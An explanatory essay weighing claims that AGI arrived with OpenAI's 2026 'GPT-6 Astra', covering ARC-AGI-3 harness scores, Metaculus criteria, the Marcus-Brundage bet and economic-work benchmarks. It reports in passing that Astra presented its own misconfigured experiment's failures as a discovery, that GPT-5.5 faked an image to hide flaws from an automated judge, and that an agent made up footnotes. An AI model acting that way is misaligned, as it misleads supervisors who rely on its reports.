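- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, in a contest for programs that imitate human conversation.
- Score at least 90% on Winograd sentences, in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "the sofa wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", common sense tells us that "it" is the sofa.
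- Match the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from pictures of the pages and with fewer than ten past exams in its training data.
- Learn *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, using only the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

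The system also has to be unified, which excludes a bundle of specialised programs. It should be able to explain how it solved an exam problem, for example, or describe what is happening in the game. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 could beat a human benchmark on 57 Atari games and OpenAI's GPT-3 could write fluent prose, but neither could do what the other did.

By February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, thought that AI had met three of the four criteria, all but the game. According to Blockchain News, he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the exam.

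Mollick's count follows the spirit of the criteria more than the letter. GPT-3 scored about 78% on WinoGrande, the harder set of Winograd sentences suggested in the question, though later models have done much better. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI can know how many SAT papers GPT-4 saw in training. The Loebner contest has not taken place since 2019, so no program can win its silver prize now. Still, the models of 2026 can clearly hold a conversation, resolve a pronoun and do school mathematics.

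These successes meant less than people would have expected beforehand. GPT-3 did fairly well on Winograd sentences but got simple arithmetic wrong. Before then, it was reasonable to assume that a machine would need common sense to understand the sentences, and that a machine with common sense could do much else. Such a test is useful only as long as systems can't pass it without the broader ability it is meant to indicate.

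The game may be the most important of the criteria, even though it looks the most dated, because only it tests whether a system can learn something new from limited experience. whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about an OpenAI agent that could use a computer, described the question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and open only because one unified system still had to learn the game. That seems to overrate the systems of 2020, which were good at language or at games but not both. The agent in the blog post struggled with spatial relationships, which matter a lot in a game about jumping between platforms.

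In September 2026 the investor Joey Krug had Astra play *Montezuma's Revenge*. It played through level 3 but paused to think, and Krug doubted that the run met the exact terms of the criterion. The criterion refers to real-time play, and a player who can pause before every jump has a much easier game. A player can also finish a level without entering every room. A model trained on much of the internet has probably read guides to the game too, which the question's author could hardly have foreseen, so its success would not show that it had learned the game by playing.

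According to the text that Our World in Data (2023) reproduces, the Metaculus question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the system's developers. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote. OpenAI could therefore probably have settled the matter by credibly announcing that Astra met all four criteria. It does not appear to have done so, and the question does not appear to have resolved since Krug's run.

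In February 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus was that the criteria would be met in 2026. By September 2025 it had moved to April 2027, and in the second half of 2026 Metaculus still listed the question as open, with a median of 3 September 2027. The expected date moved later even though AI improved a great deal over this period, which suggests that the question stayed open partly for lack of testing. Few people have a reason to test a modern AI system on an old Atari game under exactly these conditions, so the forecast depends partly on when somebody will run the test. Quoting it as the date of "weak AGI" ignores this dependence on testing.

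### What Brockman and Huang said

The claims made for Astra had the opposite problem, because they came without conditions. TNW's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that Astra qualified as AGI. His recorded remarks were more tentative. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he says of when AGI arrived, "I think it might be about this model", but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets their definition. Android Authority notes that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI, although Brockman personally thought "we're there".

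Brockman spoke at greater length but was just as vague. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a point in time that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. No test of Astra could disprove this, because it is a prediction about what people will call AGI.

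He said he chose this moment because he saw computer use as a possible start of the AGI era (Fortune, 2026). Until recently, developers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI to operate, and many programs offered no way to build one. An AI that can read the screen and work the mouse and keyboard can try to use any software a person can. That is a real gain in breadth, though the AI may still fail at the tasks it tries. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use.

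Brockman could have applied either of OpenAI's own two definitions of AGI. The Charter's definition is about economically valuable work, and the other describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to both in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She thinks the first depends on a value judgment about which work matters, and that the second doesn't specify which humans, at what tasks, or with what tools. Her objection to the second seems decisive if anyone wants to use that definition as a test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that OpenAI left one of its own benchmarks of economic work out of the launch, the kind of evidence most relevant to its Charter. The omission is more telling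 because the Charter's definition is at least partly measurable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently gone further than Johnson, calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

Jensen Huang was blunter than Brockman. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a post in which Huang announced that AGI had arrived and mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained Astra. An earlier version, which he deleted, gave the number as 300,000. Huang did not define AGI, and by Fortune's count he had declared it twice before.

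Huang's standard for AGI has changed. According to Huxiu, in 2024 he expected AGI within five years if it meant passing almost any exam that people take. In March 2026, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he took AGI to mean the ability to create a company worth a billion dollars, and said it had arrived. AInauten reports that in August he told investors Nvidia had "achieved AGI" and then dismissed the milestone as "senseless". The financial analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra's ability to build a billion-dollar company would remain hypothetical until somebody saw it happen, so evidence was missing on the only definition Huang had offered that year.

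Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang did, since Nvidia sells AI chips. Forrester quotes Marcus's longer reply, which accused Huang of "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". An incentive doesn't make a claim false, and Marcus has one too, since his reputation and a bet depend on the opposite view. His stronger point was that Huang had offered no evidence or definition, without which no independent person can check the claim.

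### One model, two scores

The most impressive evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the organisation behind Chollet's puzzles. Players get no instructions and must find out by experiment what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*.

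Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9% with OpenAI's. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both scores and attributes the difference to the harnesses. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories so that they still fit in its context window.

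The foundation ran Astra at six settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with OpenAI's harness but matters a great deal with the standard one, where the model oddly does better with none than with a little. It seems that Astra could work out the games but had trouble retaining what it learned. Better memory also made the test cheaper. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

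ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The standard harness compares models when they all get the same minimal help, while OpenAI's measures how well Astra performs with the features OpenAI designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* confirms that any developer can use those features, so a customer would care more about the second score. A researcher who wants to know whether Astra is better than a rival needs the first.

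Many people mixed up Astra's two scores. TNW admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is the fair comparison and still a huge improvement. TNW also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the standard harness but cleared every level with one built by Nvidia. If clearing ARC-AGI-3 with the right software were enough for AGI, Claude Opus 5, an older model, would also qualify.

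For AGI, much depends on whether the memory software counts as part of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues treat some external aids as ways of hiding a weak memory, and ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage with the standard harness. Brockman told Stratechery that such questions are "details" and that what matters is whether the system as a whole can learn and adapt. He has a point, because we don't judge employees by how they remember things. But this memory lasts through only one game, and the 99.9% is not evidence that the system could remember last month's work as an employee does.

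Astra's efficiency may be more significant than either score. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, taken the median number of actions among those who finished it. Running with OpenAI's harness, Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of the levels. Once it had grasped the rules, it usually acted at least as efficiently as people do. The foundation had expected efficiency to go on separating people from machines, because an AI might solve a game only after far more trial and error. The Metaculus question used *Montezuma's Revenge* to test for this sort of ability. The new test has the advantage that no guides to its private games exist online, but it doesn't test quick reactions, since the player can take as long as it likes over each turn.

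ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is close to Chollet's view of intelligence. Even so, it wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games are short and predictable and have clear goals, unlike most of what people learn to do. A nurse on a new ward, for example, has to learn the routines, which colleagues to trust, and what to do when instructions conflict.

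Within weeks, the test could do little to distinguish the leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 97% or more for new models from Google and Anthropic by mid-November, and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. *Results* also shows that a high score on one test in the series can reveal little about performance on the next. In October a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 94.5% on the first ARC test and 78.1% on the second, but only 5.8% on the third, so its score on the first test was a poor sign of general ability.

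The foundation plans to keep replacing its tests as AI masters them. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it means no single test in the series can mark the arrival of AGI. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that an eight-year-old can do some trivial things that Astra can't. He also doubted that there would ever be a single test for AGI, because the ability is supposed to be general.

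OpenAI's launch announcement is another reason to treat the figures with care. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies and found that the company had changed five of the published results after launch. Astra's hallucination rate, for instance, went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Not every change favoured Astra, and OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. That is believable, and it is a good reason not to base a historic claim on small differences, but it can't explain a gap of 37 points between two harnesses.

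Tests from outside OpenAI gave less dramatic results. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its predecessor had the same score, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored five points higher. A combined score can hide a large gain in one area, but it is hard to see why general intelligence should have begun with Astra if a rival that was already available scored higher on a broad measure.

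### Measuring Astra against everyone's tests

Since neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test, the AGI Society, a research organisation connected with the annual AGI conference, compared Astra with tests that other people had proposed over more than seventy years. These include the Turing test, Nilsson's employment test and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In another proposed test, a robot takes a university course alongside human students.

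The comparison mainly shows how few of these tests anyone had tried on Astra. The AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing and Lovelace tests, and no one had directly evaluated Astra on other dimensions of general intelligence. The coffee and student tests require a body, which Astra doesn't have, so a verdict on them depends on whether AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

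The available scores were very uneven. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office work. Averaging these scores would mean little, because the tests differ in difficulty and most have no human score for comparison. The scores support the view that Astra was extremely good at some things and unreliable at others.

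The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with another system's work. A more capable internal model had produced OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra had helped put it into a form that a computer could check. OpenAI had announced the proof within days of the two men's statements, so many people connected the announcement with those statements. A company's systems may together be able to do things that no single one of them can, which is why the Metaculus question requires a unified system.

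People who accept the same facts about Astra can still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models. They were poor at most things, but people could ask them to do an open-ended range of tasks that nobody had specifically trained them for. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks today's models don't qualify because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. On either view, AGI did not arrive in September 2026.

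Unusually, the market research firm Forrester published its criteria for AGI a year in advance and then applied them to Astra. It defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools. It judged that Astra clearly builds tools, learns only within a session and collaborates rather weakly, which makes it "competent AGI", the lowest of four stages. Publishing the criteria first was admirable, but they are too permissive, since a system can reach the lowest stage by working in one specific domain under close supervision. Most people would call such a system narrow, and it would not meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires "highly autonomous systems".

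### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus had a more demanding list ready. In December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, thought that it would. Both accepted that success would be strong evidence of generality. The tasks fall into three levels:

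| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer searching questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without making things up; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
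| The most accomplished people | Write Pulitzer-quality books; write Oscar-quality screenplays; make Nobel-quality discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be at least 91% confident of winning (20 ÷ 22) for the bet to be worth making on money alone.

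The bet's terms avoid some of Metaculus's problems. The judges can count a task as feasible even if no company has tried it, so a lack of commercial interest can't hold up the result indefinitely. The systems may be tailored to each task, with up to roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage also left out physical tasks so that slow progress in robotics wouldn't decide the bet.

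After Huang's post, Marcus judged that Astra met only one or two of the ten criteria, according to 0dev's *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*. Forrester accused him of shifting the standard from AGI towards superintelligence, and pointed out that he had also helped develop the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues published, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult.

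Forrester is right that some of the tasks are too hard. A system must pass eight tasks, and only six are at the first two levels, so it must do at least two things that hardly any human can do. A person can have general intelligence without having written a prizewinning screenplay. But the complaint about moving goalposts is unfair, because Marcus and Brundage signed their bet 20 months before Astra came out and about ten months before the other definition appeared.

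The easier tasks may decide the bet. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was produced with little human direction and checked by computer, comes close to meeting two of the four hardest tasks. Judges could still dispute whether it is "paradigm-shifting", and the rule for the proofs requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different fields. If AI completes those two tasks but can't write prizewinning books or screenplays, it needs all six of the easier tasks, and several of these demand reliability. If a model gets 99% of its factual claims right and an obituary contains 50 of them, only about 60% of its obituaries would be free of errors (0.99⁵⁰). Small errors, such as the wrong name for someone's school, could therefore keep an AI from showing its generality even if it can settle a famous problem in mathematics.

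### A definition written into a contract

For several years, a large amount of money depended on the meaning of AGI. OpenAI's early agreements gave Microsoft, its main investor, rights to OpenAI's technology except AGI, and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to resist.

According to the journalist Jeremy Kahn, the two companies dealt with this by defining AGI in their contract as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. This definition appeals to lawyers because accountants can estimate profits and nobody has to define intelligence. But profits depend on prices and competition as well as ability. A fairly narrow product could pass the threshold if a billion people paid for it, while a fully general AI might never pass it if rivals sold something equally good and drove the price down to the cost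 of the electricity.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new arrangement that would require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Some of Microsoft's rights, and the share of revenue that OpenAI paid it, would depend on the panel's decision. The panel removed the obvious conflict of interest, but the announcement didn't include a definition for the experts to apply. Metaculus's question and the bet between Marcus and Brundage also leave disputed cases to a small group of people. That is probably unavoidable with a concept this vague, but it is easier to accept when a $2,000 donation is at stake than when a contract is worth billions and the losing side would have a strong reason to challenge the experts' choice of definition.

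The panel never had to rule on Astra, because in 2026 the companies amended the agreement again so that OpenAI's payments run until 2030, subject to a cap, however its technology progresses. At Astra's launch, a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. According to an account that Siegler quotes, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Welcoming reporters to the AGI era therefore did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

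## Measuring the share of work AI can do and its effect on growth

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure how much of that work AI can do, mostly by giving models tasks that people have been paid to do.

### Two samples of paid work

OpenAI built one of the best-known tests, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It draws on the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations that have the highest total earnings and consist mainly of work on a computer, such as law, journalism and property broking. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into tasks, each with a request, any files it required and a finished product.

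*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects, most of them bought from people on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers by the project. The projects include architectural plans, animations, product designs, video games and data analysis. An AI agent gets the brief and the input files and has to produce everything the client ordered.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
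|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, of which experts graded 220 | 240 projects in 23 categories of freelance work |
| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | About 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| Judges | Experts in the same occupation, who were not told which work was AI's | Three trained evaluators, by majority vote |
| Standard | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good, and a reasonable client would accept it |
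| Best result in 2025 | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5's result in 2025 | About 39% | 1.7% |

Scores on both tests rose quickly. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals on GDPval by February 2026. On the Remote Labor Index, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects. Some of that rise came from better support for the newer models, which had up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised their output until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

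The companies have since replaced both models. OpenAI did not include a GDPval score in the results it published for GPT-6 Astra.

### Why one score is so much higher

GPT-5 was scored on both tests in 2025, so the gap between its two results comes from the tests. The choice of tasks probably explains most of it. GDPval is full of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce fairly well. The Remote Labor Index has much more design, video and 3D modelling. Mazeika and colleagues found that AI did well at logos, sound effects, reports and interactive charts. Its failures included floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches and an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

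A model's performance also depends on how much context it gets. Patwardhan and colleagues put everything a model had to know into the request. When they cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a figure, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. But the freelance briefs also contain enough information to do the job, so context may explain less of the difference between the two tests than of the difference between either test and an ordinary office, where people often have to find out what the job is.

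Judges on the two tests also answer different questions. A GDPval judge decides which of two pieces of work is better, so a poor piece can win if the other is worse. On the Remote Labor Index, a judge must also think that a client would accept the work. Experts on GDPval agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Random disagreement pulls scores towards 50%, the score any model would get if judges chose at random, so a weak model looks closer to parity than it is. Agreement on the Remote Labor Index was 94%, but agreeing was easier because nearly all the AI work clearly failed.

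Finally, one fault can ruin a whole freelance project, even if the rest of the work is good. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files.

Neither score measures the share of the economy's work that AI can do. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but would have earned only 1.2% of the money, $1,720 out of $143,991, because it succeeded at the lower-paid ones. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to be more useful as its scores on such tests improve. But they think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to mean that AI could do all the work of a digital profession.

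### What parity is worth to an employer

Patwardhan and colleagues' cost figures show why a model can match professionals and still leave them with most of the work. The average graded task takes a professional 404 minutes and takes GPT-5 about four and a half, so the model looks 90 times faster. But somebody has to check the result, which takes about 109 minutes, and do the task again if the result isn't good enough. If *M* is the model's time, *R* the checking time, *H* the professional's time and *w* the chance that the model's work is good enough, the expected time is

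M + R + (1 − w) × H

For GPT-5, with *w* at 39%, this gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. The older GPT-4o won so rarely that using it this way would have slowed people down. At *w* = 50%, or roughly parity, the saving would be 22%. Even a model that never lost would make the professional only about 3.6 times as fast, because the professional would still have to check its work.

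These estimates somewhat understate the savings from AI, since the experts thought many of GPT-5's losing outputs were usable. They also leave out the time that managers already spend checking human work. Still, the largest savings come only when an employer trusts AI enough to stop checking its work, which would have been reckless with GPT-5. Experts rated about 3% of its losses, or about one in 55 of all tasks, as catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis.

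AI might also take over the checking, but the Center for AI Safety got discouraging results when it tried this. It built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older AI models matched those of people. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the flaws in the actual three-dimensional model were visible only to someone who opened it.

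### The length of task AI can handle

To find a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to the model. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Huxiu's figures for Astra were about twelve hours at 50% and seventy minutes at 80%, which makes *b* about 0.6. The same curve implies a 90% chance of success only on tasks of up to about 18 minutes, and a one-in-three chance on a task that takes a person a 40-hour week. These are extrapolations, but they show how much the headline task length depends on the chosen success rate.

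The right success rate to require depends on how much harm a failure does. A programmer who can test code in seconds may be happy with an agent that fails half the time, because a failed attempt does little harm, but a payroll department couldn't accept even the 80% success rate.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. In February 2026, Epoch AI cited METR's finding that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involved looking at a screen and using a mouse. These shorter horizons were doubling roughly twice a year, about as fast as the main horizon, which would put screen work about three years behind. Astra's progress in using computers may have narrowed the gap since then.

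The method doesn't apply to some work. On the Remote Labor Index, AI is no less likely to succeed at projects that took people longer. The Center for AI Safety points out that current models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but can't transcribe music that a skilled musician would write down quickly. On GDPval, however, models do best on tasks of under two hours, as expected. A forecast that AI will be able to do "month-long tasks" by some date is therefore mainly a forecast about software and similar work.

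### Astra on office work

Astra's launch results include two tests of more ordinary work. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test from the business software company Zapier, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which is meant to cover many occupations.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 18.1% | 26.9% | 17.4% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 48.7% |

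Judging by AutomationBench alone, OpenAI has more than doubled its models' ability to do office work, but on Agents' Last Exam the gain is about a tenth. The size of the AutomationBench gain is also uncertain. Zapier's announcement, as reposted by eChai Ventures, gives Sol a score of 28.8%, over ten points higher than in OpenAI's table. Different settings could explain the gap, but it is nearly half the improvement that OpenAI's table shows. OpenAI gives no human score for either test, so we can't tell from these figures how close Astra is to an office worker.

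*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of this kind should not choose fields by their share of GDP or from an official list of occupations, because AI's impact is so uneven and many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Its own test has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and materials science, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking what the most advanced models are good for, but it doesn't help determine whether AI can do most economically valuable work, because that requires sampling dull and badly paid work too.

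### A research group tests its own jobs

Epoch AI gave up some rigour to get closer to a real job. Early in 2026, its researcher Anson Ho chose three pieces of work that people there had actually done, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI agent to do it. All three attempts failed:

- *Rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model.* Claude Code quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from those of the real model.
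- *Writing an article about a set of survey results.* After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, Claude's draft still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again.
- *Publishing a finished article online.* ChatGPT's web browser copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

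Ho finds the third task boring rather than hard, and usually does it in about two hours. For each of the three tasks, he gave AI at most a 10% chance of being able to do it by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by a date between late 2027 and early 2029. But he didn't expect to lose his job as soon as AI could do all three. For instance, if AI learned to prepare good questions for a podcast guest, people would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording.

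One person's judgment on three tasks he chose himself is weak evidence, so Epoch AI ran a larger version of the exercise. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work.

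That doesn't mean AI could do 65% of the work, since Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the AI's work on every task. The requirements that AI met may also have been the easy ones. When Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models, it set their limits so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a discovery about the models, which a supervisor who read only the conclusion might have believed.

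The score also leaves out some of AI's progress. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that work. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks AI has mastered, the score could stay below 100% no matter how much of the group's work AI takes over. Economists face the same problem when they measure automation by the tasks people still do.

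### Work that none of these tests sample

All these tests cover only work that people can do on a computer, so they leave out cooking, cleaning, building, lifting patients and repairing pipes. GDPval's nine sectors don't include farming or construction. Workers in its 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, between a quarter and a third of American wages. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that AI could do the work in other occupations.

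These tests also miss much of what office workers do. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on confidential personal information, a company's own software, extensive unwritten know-how, or talking to other people. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring because it requires contact with the client, project management because it requires a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Epoch AI's tasks do require models to gather context, but they come from one small research group.

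Because of these gaps, a system could score 100% on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index without meeting the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires AI to outperform people at "most" economically valuable work. The tests are better at showing that AI has not met this standard. If an AI can't finish most freelance projects when it has the full brief and every file, it probably can't replace the people who do them.

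### Thresholds in economic statistics

Rather than sample the work, an economist can wait for automation to show up in the statistics. Three thresholds are in use:

- **TFP growth several times its historical rate.** Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek define transformative AI this way in their research agenda. American TFP has grown by roughly 1% a year in recent decades, so if "several" means three to five, the threshold is 3% to 5%.
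- **World growth of 10% a year.** Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, proposed this test for AGI in a podcast interview in February 2025, in which he dismissed companies' own announcements that they had reached it.
- **World growth of 30% a year.** Forecasters often use this figure in questions about explosive growth. It is close to the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

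At the start of 2026, the International Monetary Fund expected the world economy to grow by a little over 3% that year. Growth would have to triple to pass Nadella's test and rise nearly tenfold to reach 30%. The official American TFP figure for 2026 will not come out until 2027, so nobody can yet apply the first test to the year in which Brockman and Huang said AGI had arrived.

The TFP test differs from the other two in more than strictness. Suppose capital receives a third of income, and an economy increases its stock of machines by 30% in a year, with no change in labour or technique. Output grows by 10%, which is enough to pass Nadella's test, but TFP does not grow. In another economy, TFP grows by 4% and the stock of machines by 6%. Output grows by only 6%, so this economy passes the TFP test and fails Nadella's.

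Nadella's test defines AGI by its effects. A machine that could do everything a person can would not count as AGI until enough firms had bought it, enough power stations were running and enough governments had allowed its use. If cheap fusion power raised world growth to 10%, the test would be met even if AI had played no part. Nadella's company, Microsoft, also had an interest in a demanding standard, because in early 2025 its rights to OpenAI's technology still excluded AGI. One merit of the test is that no AI company can pass it by choosing a favourable benchmark. But it measures whether AI has made the world richer, which is what "transformative AI" already referred to.

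### Why the statistics can be late or wrong

Statisticians publish growth figures after the fact and revise them for years as better data arrive. TFP is especially sensitive to revision because it is what remains after subtracting the contribution of labour and capital. If statisticians first estimate growth at 2.5%, of which TFP accounts for 1 point, and later lower the total to 2%, TFP growth falls by half. It also takes more than one good year to show a lasting change. Because new technology also spreads slowly, Patwardhan and colleagues tested AI's abilities directly.

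Growth can also pass a threshold for reasons unrelated to AI. The world economy grew by about 6% in 2021, roughly twice its usual rate, because it was recovering from the pandemic. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinational companies had moved valuable assets onto the books of their Irish subsidiaries. Other events can also hide AI's effect on growth. If AI added three percentage points to growth in a year when a financial crisis took away four, growth would still slow.

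AI's contribution to growth is even harder to isolate when AI use and growth have a common cause. Cheap electricity, for example, would encourage companies to run more AI and also help steelworks and railways. AI use and growth would then rise together even if AI contributed very little.

GDP also misses some of what AI produces. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by Coyle and Poquiz, who argue that official statistics overlook free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. Suppose a family replaces a tutor it pays $2,000 a year with an equally good AI tutor that is free. The $2,000 of tutoring disappears from GDP, and total output recovers only if the tutor finds other paid work. If AI made much advice, teaching and entertainment nearly free, people could be much better off even if GDP grew at its usual rate.

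An investment boom has the opposite effect, because it raises growth before AI has automated anything. GDP includes the building of data centres, whether or not anyone uses them. If a country raises its spending on them from 1% of GDP to 3% in one year, using workers and materials that would otherwise have been idle, this adds about two percentage points to growth. Imported chips add nothing, because GDP counts only what the country produces. If spending then stays at the new level, it adds roughly nothing to growth the next year. A boom of this size could look like the start of a transformation, but it is unlikely to push world growth past 10% by itself, because investment would have to jump by about 7% of the world's output in one year.

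The same boom distorts TFP. While companies are building data centres they don't yet use, capital grows faster than output, and TFP looks worse than it is. Once the data centres are in use, output rises with little new capital, and TFP looks better. An economist could therefore conclude that technical progress slumped and then surged, even though the technology improved steadily.

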